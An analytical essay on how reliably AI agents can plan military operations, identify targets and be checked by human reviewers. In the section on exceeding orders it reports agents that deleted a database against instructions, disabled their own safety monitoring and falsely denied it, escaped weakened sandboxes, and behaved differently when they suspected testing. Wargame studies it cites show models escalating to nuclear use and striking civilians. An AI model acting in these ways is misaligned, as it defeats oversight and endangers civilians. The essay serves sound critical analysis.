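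A model can indeed do only a limited amount of computation, and no model could compare all 10²⁶ ways of assigning 20 weapons to 20 targets. But the theorem is too broad. Since d is usually in the thousands, N² × d is larger than n³ whenever n is smaller than d. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes a million multiplications by the ordinary method, a tiny fraction of what the Llama model used on 17 tokens, so a shortage of operations doesn't explain a wrong answer.

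A model can also spread a hard problem over more steps, because it computes again for each token it writes and can write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, because each step is still limited and many complex tasks need far more tokens than the model has. The limit on each step is a weak objection, since a computer processor also does very little at a time and solves large problems by storing results and continuing. The limited supply of tokens is a real constraint, but it matters most for problems whose difficulty rises very steeply with size, and ordinary computers can't solve those by exhaustive search either.

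Tools are the better solution for weapon assignment, because an agent can pass the calculation to an optimizer. Sikka and Sikka accept that composite systems and groups of models can do more than a single model. Their argument is therefore a good reason not to let a language model work out a large assignment by itself, but a weak objection to an agent that uses the right software.

Their point about verification is also weaker in practice. They calculate that proving a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but this assumes that the verifier can't use shortcuts, which optimizers routinely do. A commander also seldom needs proof that a plan is the best possible, and checking that every aircraft has enough fuel takes only simple arithmetic.

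Other researchers have proved that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but argues that good enough training data can make such inputs so rare that they hardly matter. Neither proof shows how often an agent fails on military tasks, which an armed force needs to know.

### Doing more than the order allows

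An agent can also complete its task by doing something nobody authorized. Suppose it has to stop enemy tanks from crossing a river and takes drones assigned to another unit, because this improves its chances. If the tanks don't cross, a score based on results would count the operation as a success, even though the other unit has lost its drones.

This has happened with commercial agents. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

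OpenAI has disclosed more serious cases, including two it described in October 2026 in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had by then published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. The company had also paused some of its training after an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

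Nineteen cases don't give a failure rate without the total number of tasks, which is surely enormous. But they show that a capable agent can misread the limits of an ordinary instruction and can give a false account of what it did. An officer therefore could not rely on such an agent to report whether it had stayed within its orders.

In November 2026, Anthropic put Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counted how often the model used files or credentials from outside it. This happened in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Because the sandbox was weakened, 3.1% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. The large fall from 39% suggests that developers can reduce this kind of failure quickly once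 they measure it.

Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate will be lower than the rate in real operations, and nobody yet knows by how much.

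More intelligence doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. The commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted and commonly goes beyond the task. He bases this on users' reports and his own impression of the model, and gives no error rate. Misjudging intent matters in military work because orders leave a lot unsaid. An officer told to clear a road knows that this doesn't permit shelling the village beside it. A commander who had to write down every such limit for an agent would lose much of the time it saves, and would probably still forget some.

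## How reliably can AI identify targets and judge the use of force?

An agent can follow its order exactly and still hit a school if its data describe the building as a barracks. It can also identify a building correctly but attack it when the likely civilian deaths should have ruled out a strike. Armed forces publish very little about how often either mistake happens. The public figures come from older military tests, press investigations and experiments by outsiders.

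### What Maven recognizes

According to test results from 2024, analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Maven targeting software. Snow reportedly cut Maven's rate to below 30%.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that in December 2017, a week into combat trials, Maven's first algorithm recognized people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy. The figure from six years later is probably lower because the tests used different images and counted different things, not because the software got worse. Image recognition has also improved a lot since 2024, so the 60% is a poor guide to what Maven can do now.

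The 60% detection rate also leaves out false alarms. Software that marked every object as a tank would find all the tanks, so a detection rate means little unless we also know how many trucks and tractors the software mistook for tanks.

Identifying a target involves more than finding an object. In a 2019 strike at Barisha in Syria, Maven's software flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. The software could not show who was in the vehicle.

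Results from actual wars rarely show how AI affects targeting, because other things change at the same time. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. His figures for Somalia, summarized in Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), come from the monitoring group Airwars. Airwars documented 64 strikes attributed to US forces in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. But the United States had also loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, so the figures can't isolate the effect of the software.

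### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose an army searches an area with 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers. Its software flags 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. The software therefore flags 90 launchers and 495 other vehicles, so only 15% of the flags are right. Yet it has classified 9,495 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, and its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate.

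The share of correct flags depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the software examines. If b is the base rate, s the share of real targets that the software flags, and f the share of other objects that it flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

The table applies this formula to the same software in areas with more or fewer launchers.

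| Launchers among 10,000 vehicles | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Once an army has destroyed most of the launchers, its situation matches the lower rows of this table. Launchers are rarer, so a larger share of the software's flags are false alarms, even though the software hasn't changed.

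Checking flagged targets with a second sensor can make identification much more reliable. If another sensor with the same error rates examines the 585 vehicles flagged in the first example, it will confirm 81 launchers and about 25 other vehicles, which raises the share of correct flags from 15% to 76%. The second sensor doesn't help if the same decoy fools both.

The base rate also helps to interpret the error rate reported for Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover relays a 10% error rate from reports in +972 and the Guardian, along with a count of 37,000 potential targets. The 10% presumably means that one in ten of the people marked, or about 3,700, were not militants. If it meant that the software wrongly marked one civilian in ten, screening 500,000 civilians would have produced 50,000 false alarms, more than the total number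 of people it reportedly marked.

The figure also depends on who counts as a militant. According to Fortune (2024), Israel had historically allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative, but the +972 investigation described a much less discriminating program after October 7. A looser definition can make more of the software's identifications count as correct, but it also weakens the case for killing each person identified.

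The Israeli military calls Lavender a database and says that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. But one source told +972 that they spent 20 seconds on each target, according to The Conversation.

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, tries to reconcile the two accounts. They could both be true if the rules required a proper check but officers under pressure skipped it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems. The only source for the 10% figure is therefore still anonymous officials.

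### Snow, decoys and old files

Recognition software learns from examples that people have labeled. Maven's training data included at least four million images of military objects, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. If few of those images showed tanks under snow, the software would have had little basis for recognizing them, which may explain its drop in accuracy in bad weather. More examples can fix this for conditions that developers foresee, but a new war may bring terrain, vehicles or camouflage that they did not expect.

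An enemy will also try to cause mistakes. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a training exercise in which an algorithm found an inflatable tank in satellite images and a Marine missile system struck it. The exercise succeeded because the inflatable stood in for a real tank. But armies also use inflatable tanks as decoys, and striking one in a war would waste a missile.

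Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes simulations in which several language models wrote software to follow a vehicle that someone had already designated. The best model's software usually succeeded when the vehicle was parked and brightly colored. No model's software succeeded consistently when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or stood among decoys. The simulations tested only tracking, and deciding what to track may be easier or harder.

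Old data are a different problem, because better image recognition doesn't help if nobody compares a target's file with a recent picture. A target database may contain thousands of sites that analysts last examined years ago. A planning agent accepts these entries unless its instructions or checking software make it look at the date.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

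The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images indicate that walls separated it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The military's file still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

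Other news organizations reached similar conclusions. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. In July, CNN cited three sources who said the military had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

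Time and staff were also short. The US government wanted an overwhelming first strike, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The defense secretary had dismantled most of the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these units reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

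Because of the mistake in the database, the site was entered into Maven with its old label, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff needed hours to prepare such lists in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. The officials said that some personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function that reviews the intelligence again and looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

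These accounts make it fairly clear that AI did not create the false label, since it was years old. They also suggest that Maven helped the error go unnoticed by speeding up the work and leading some staff to believe wrongly that the software was checking it. They do not show whether Maven ranked the school highly or simply kept it on a list that people had drawn up.

The role of language models is even less certain. Air Force Times reports that Maven used Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Neither report shows that Claude handled the school's file.

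The Pentagon has not released its findings, although officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the defense secretary's advisers wanted to delay its release until after the elections. For now, the public account depends on anonymous officials, some of whom may prefer to blame software, another agency or staff cuts. A United Nations fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

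Even with recent pictures, some AI models would not have noticed the mistake. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked language models to mark military targets in satellite images of the area. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, when the wall had stood for years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials, or 69%. With so few trials, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that this was double the rate of any other company's model and that OpenAI's three models never marked the school.

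OpenAI's three models never marked the school in the original task, but they marked it 28%, 41% and 34% of the time when the researchers presented the task as a game, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. Their original rate of zero may therefore partly reflect caution about the request, and it doesn't prove that they recognized a school. Claude's rate hardly changed in the game version, at 72%.

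Vals AI did not set out to measure targeting accuracy, and a military system would have maps, reports and other sensors as well as photographs. Anthropic told Bloomberg that the test assessed Claude's image recognition, not its competence in any real operation. That is a fair limit on the result, but a headquarters still shouldn't count on a general-purpose model to recognize a school in an overhead image.

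### Language models in wargames

Even when every target is correctly identified, someone has to decide how much force to use. Researchers have studied how language models make this choice mostly through wargames about international crises. The games show how models weigh force against restraint, but the stakes and options differ from those in a military planning cell, where the decision may be which weapon to use on a bridge.

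In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, act as the leaders of eight invented countries over 14 turns, while another model described the consequences of each move. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five models showed statistically significant escalation at first. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models.

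Those experiments had no human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on much of the overall approach, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario strongly affected their responses.

The most detailed recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

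| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are for the battlefield, while strategic strikes hit the enemy's homeland. The last column overstates how often GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to imitate accidents, and this rule produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. The model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, neither of which is moderate. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

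In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. Models de-escalated only by using less violence.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This finding perhaps matters most for military planning, since real orders usually come with a time limit. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

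The game may also have encouraged escalation. Every match produced a winner, mostly by knockout, and a model that gave ground moved closer to losing. Payne finds the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but real leaders have never faced these rules. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons far more readily than presidents do, because nobody dies in a game. The sample is also small, with 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. All three models are now well behind the best ones.

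Wording affects these results, as it does in other tests of agents. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the models' decisions. It tries to account for this by repeating each scenario, shuffling the order of the answers and adding different framing sentences to otherwise identical cases. These steps make the measurements more trustworthy but don't make the models' advice more stable.

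Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) indicates. This does not necessarily make them look safer in a wargame, because a model that treats the scenario as a strategy game may show less restraint than it would in a real headquarters.

A command post also differs from all these games because its staff includes lawyers and intelligence officers who can object, and an agent there would normally have a narrower task than leading a country. The studies are therefore good evidence that general-purpose models don't reliably lean toward restraint, but weak evidence of how often a planning agent would recommend too much force.

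### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of the law of war apply directly to the choice of targets. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives and fighters, never civilians or soldiers who have surrendered. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested both concerns in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acted as national decision-makers and chose from a fixed catalog of actions, in which each strike had an assigned number of expected civilian casualties. All three models chose some civilian targets, breaching the legal principle of distinction at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%.

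The models differed greatly. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. As Drinkall points out, an armed force choosing between models is therefore also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The models also tolerated more harm as a crisis went on, with the average casualty value rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the later ones. A test of a single decision would not have shown this increase.

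Drinkall used ordinary commercial models and doesn't claim to predict how a version adapted for military use would behave. A targeting system could block many breaches of distinction with conventional code that rejects any target on a no-strike list. That would have stopped a model from choosing a site identified as a hospital, but it would not have protected the school in Minab, which the military had on file as a legitimate target.

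Some breaches depend on what people are doing at that moment, so a list can't prevent them. Vals AI placed almost 200 camera views in a computer-generated battlefield modeled on eastern Ukraine and asked models to mark military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, 14 civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. These examples show that current models make such mistakes, but they don't establish an error rate, and Vals AI says it did not specifically evaluate compliance with the law of armed conflict.

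A broader test, ARMOR 2025, evaluates 21 commercial models on 519 questions based on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, according to gentic.news. Such questions can show whether a model can recall the rules, but applying them is harder. A model that can correctly define a protected person may still fail to detect that a person in a blurred image has his hands up.

Proportionality is the hardest part to test. Drinkall's casualty values measure how much civilian harm a model accepts, but whether that harm is proportionate also depends on what the attack would achieve. Ten expected civilian deaths might be excessive for destroying one truck but lawful for destroying the headquarters that directs an offensive. The law sets no ratio between the two, and experienced lawyers can disagree about the same strike. A fair test would have to give the same cases to models and several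 military lawyers, then compare how much the models disagree with the lawyers to how much the lawyers disagree with each other.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces have adopted language models for targeting far faster than evaluators have learned to test them for real-world use. It recommends testing the whole system, including the people who work with it, under the conditions in which forces use it.

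## Does human approval catch the errors?

Armed forces usually answer worries about AI errors by promising that a person will make the final decision. But US rules don't always require this, and even when a person decides, they may still approve a bad plan.

### What US policy requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, whose latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Choosing the area, the time and the kinds of target before switching on an autonomous weapon can be enough. Senior officials also have to review most such weapons before the military develops and fields them.

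Garamone (2023) explains in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators who use these weapons must still act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded market could break the directive, even though it doesn't require approval of each target.

It is unclear whether the directive changed in 2026. On June 5 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, and Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report, says the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of that month. The Pentagon could have issued one without publishing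 it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. That doctrine says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports. It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them.

Congress may define "appropriate levels of human judgment" more precisely. Under the Senate committee's draft, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, according to the Arms Control Association. The military would record the data and logic behind each choice of target and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft still wouldn't require approval of each strike, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon wants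 to cut by two-thirds. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* appeared.

The Pentagon doesn't always follow its own guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, although the Pentagon's 2021 guidelines encourage this. The office that teaches these guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the officials may still arrange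 monitoring.

### Precautions and weapons reviews

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Besides distinction and proportionality, the law requires attackers to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

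What is feasible depends partly on the time available. An agent that writes a plan in a minute could leave the staff more time to check it, which would give the army less excuse for skipping the check. But if the army uses the saved time to attack more targets, each one may get no more attention than before. A UN mission has found that the United States failed in this duty at Minab.

The protocol also requires states to examine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts these legal reviews as a matter of policy. They work well for a missile, which behaves much the same from year to year. An agent is harder to review because its behavior can change whenever the developer updates the model or the agent's memory grows. Lawyers might not review planning software at all if the military doesn't classify it as a weapon, which is a practical reason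 for CSIS's proposal to count targeting software as a weapon system.

The Pentagon is trying to speed up some reviews. In a memo signed on September 28, 2026, the defense secretary said that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Ten days may be enough to review a jammer that resembles an approved one, but a similar deadline for planning agents would leave little time for testing. Someone would also have to decide whether each new version of the model was a material change.

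### The UN talks

No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. For more than a decade, countries have discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The draft text that Davidovic examined calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Like the American phrase, this wording allows that judgment to be made before a weapon is switched on.

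Under an earlier draft, which came closer to requiring approval, a person had to check certain targets identified by AI before a strike. At the end of talks in early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats got this provision removed, along with the requirement that weapons work predictably and reliably, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, another summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

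The convention's members then met in Geneva from November 16 to 20. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had urged them to start negotiating a binding treaty, with a one-year deadline. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. All 128 members have to agree, so a few can block the rest.

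Negotiators agreed on a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to write an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had backed negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto, so some observers want to be ready to move the talks elsewhere. A treaty without the main military powers would be easier to agree on but would not bind the countries with the most advanced technology.

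### How readily people accept bad advice

Even if the rules did require a person to approve every plan, that person might defer to the software. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice is called automation bias, and few researchers have measured it in soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries.

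Participants looked at an aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that it was still being tested. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

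The cadets changed their answers about 60% as often as the civilians. The rates are 6.5% and 11.6% in the paper's text but 14% and 23% in its tables, though the ratio is similar. On the easier images, where participants could check the advice, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets did so less often. The 9% appears to be a share of all trials with those images, including the ones where the advice was right. If so, civilians followed more than 9% of the wrong advice they received.

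Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. In the practice rounds they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. Officers who review AI-written plans outside their own specialty, as many participants in the Air Force trials would have had to, may be in a similar position to the civilians.

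The experiment also made it relatively easy to resist bad advice, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the adviser's. A commander who receives a finished plan usually sees the machine's answer first.

Other experiments found larger effects. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two simulations in which people identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard a robot's opinion. The opinions were random, yet they reduced participants' accuracy by about 20%. Participants were more reluctant to change their minds after identifying someone as a civilian than as an enemy.

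Experienced people catch more AI errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

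A better tool might make its remaining errors harder to catch. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with software that is always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varies. The radiologists' tool was wrong in 30% of the later cases. A reviewer who has seen 50 good plans in a row may check the next one less carefully.

### How many flawed plans get through

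Suppose an agent writes 1,000 plans and 97% of them are viable, like those of the best tool in DASH-3. Thirty are then flawed. A reviewer who catches 70% of the flawed plans stops 21 and lets nine through. In general, if v is the share of viable plans and c the share of flawed plans that the reviewer catches:

flawed plans approved = number of plans × (1 − v) × (1 − c)

The catch rates in the table are assumptions, because the Air Force trials did not publish any.

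| Viable plans | Flawed plans caught | Flawed plans per 1,000 | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 90% | 30 | 3 |
| 97% | 70% | 30 | 9 |
| 97% | 20% | 30 | 24 |
| 99% | 10% | 10 | 9 |
| 70% | 70% | 300 | 90 |

The second and fourth rows have the same result. If the software improves from 97% to 99% but the reviewer comes to trust it so much that they catch only 10% of the flawed plans, the better software brings no benefit.

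Reviewers also reject good plans. If the reviewer with the 70% catch rate wrongly rejects 5% of the viable plans, that adds about 49 rejections, for a total of 70. If the staff replaces those 70 with its own plans, and only 48% of these are viable, as with people's plans in DASH-3, about 36 of the replacements will be flawed. Adding the nine flawed plans the reviewer missed makes 45, compared with 30 without any review. If the staff instead sends the 70 back to the software, and 97% of the new versions are viable, the total number of flawed plans is about 11. A good staff should do better than 48%, but reviewers who spot a fault still shouldn't assume that their own plan is safer.

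Review also takes time. The software in DASH-2 produced ten plans in about eight seconds. If a person spends five minutes reviewing each plan, all ten take 50 minutes. Reviewing only the top three would take 15 minutes, about as long as people in that trial needed to write three plans themselves. On that assumption, the software saves time only if people review less thoroughly, review fewer plans or share the work.

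Several reviewers can realistically share the work at some targeting speeds. In the war with Iran, US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day with Maven's help. At five minutes per target, four people could review them all in a working day, for a total of about 28 hours. But Maven can reportedly generate 1,000 recommendations an hour, which would keep more than 80 reviewers constantly busy. Five minutes is also not long if the reviewer has to find a recent picture of the target and compare it with the file. A force that cuts staff because the software is fast may be cutting the people it needs for review.

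### What the reviewer doesn't see

A reviewer can catch a flaw only if there is some sign of it in the plan or the evidence. Davidovic doubts there will be one when an agent has prepared both. Programmers set the points at which older software had to ask a person, but an agent can decide for itself when to ask. Even if it is instructed to "consult the operator when confidence is low", a language model has to interpret that instruction.

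In her example, an agent remembers that tree shade once changed the apparent color of an enemy vehicle. In a similar case, it may accept a lower level of confidence or send another sensor to look, without consulting anyone. Either choice could be sensible, but the operator sees only that the agent has identified a vehicle.

Agents also interpret conflicting reports. Suppose an agent has to stop enemy tanks from crossing a river and proposes bombing the bridge. A patrol has reported refugees on the road to the bridge, but a later drone flight showed none. The agent treats the patrol's report as out of date and leaves it out of its summary for the commander, who reads the summary carefully and approves the strike. A commander who had seen the patrol's report might have asked for another look at the road.

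Davidovic considers the objection that people could monitor the agent's decisions as it makes them. She thinks only another AI system could follow them, because the agent makes so many so quickly, and that second system would also have to interpret them. She leaves open whether people supervising the second system would have enough control. The objection is stronger for slow operations than she allows. An officer with six hours before the bridge strike has time to read a list of the reports the agent discarded, if the software keeps one.

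Human analysts leave things out too, and people made the mistakes in the Minab file. A general who approves a target has rarely seen the raw intelligence. Whether an agent is worse depends on how often it omits something important and how easily others can discover the omission, but nobody has published a comparison with human staffs.

Her argument is stronger on responsibility than on safety. She notes that people want human judgment in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, human dignity and the ability to hold someone responsible. An agent that made fewer deadly mistakes than a human staff would improve safety even if the commander's approval were a formality. But it would still be hard to say who should answer for its remaining mistakes.

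### When human control costs lives

People can also do harm by ignoring a machine that is right. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. A rule giving humans the final decision would not have saved them. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

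Machines also have strengths that reviewers lack. The best tools in DASH-3 retained the whole briefing, while people forgot parts of it. The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense* adds that experience can limit officers to familiar solutions, while an agent can consider thousands of options. Tired people may also misjudge their own reliability. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants looked for undersea threats with automatic cues. Fatigue did not make them worse at detection with the cues, but it made them more confident in their false alarms. The cues had not improved detection when people were alert, so the study does little to support automation either.

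Delay is the most serious objection to human approval. A drone heading for a barracks may leave only seconds to respond, and soldiers may die if someone has to approve the shot. The September memo on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. That makes sense against drones, since the target is a machine and its attack is imminent, but the risk of delay is a weak reason to rush a strike on a building that has been there for years.

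Commanders can come to feel pressure to follow the AI even if nobody orders them to. The Cipher Brief describes a commander who ignores the AI's advice and then loses a battle. If the army punishes that commander, others will learn to follow the AI whatever they think of its advice. Their approval would then be weak evidence that the plan was good.

### Better ways to review a plan

Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the most effective remedies for automation bias make people critically examine a machine's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A fluent explanation of why a plan is sound may therefore make human review of it worse.

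A list of assumptions is more useful because a person can check each one. For a strike with an infrared weapon, the list might show that the plan assumes clear skies and that an analyst last examined the target file in 2016. A reviewer who checks the weather or asks for a new satellite image can find the fault without redoing the plan. The list should also include reports that the agent discarded. Ordinary code should take the dates and reports directly from the database, because a language model's account of what it did can be wrong.

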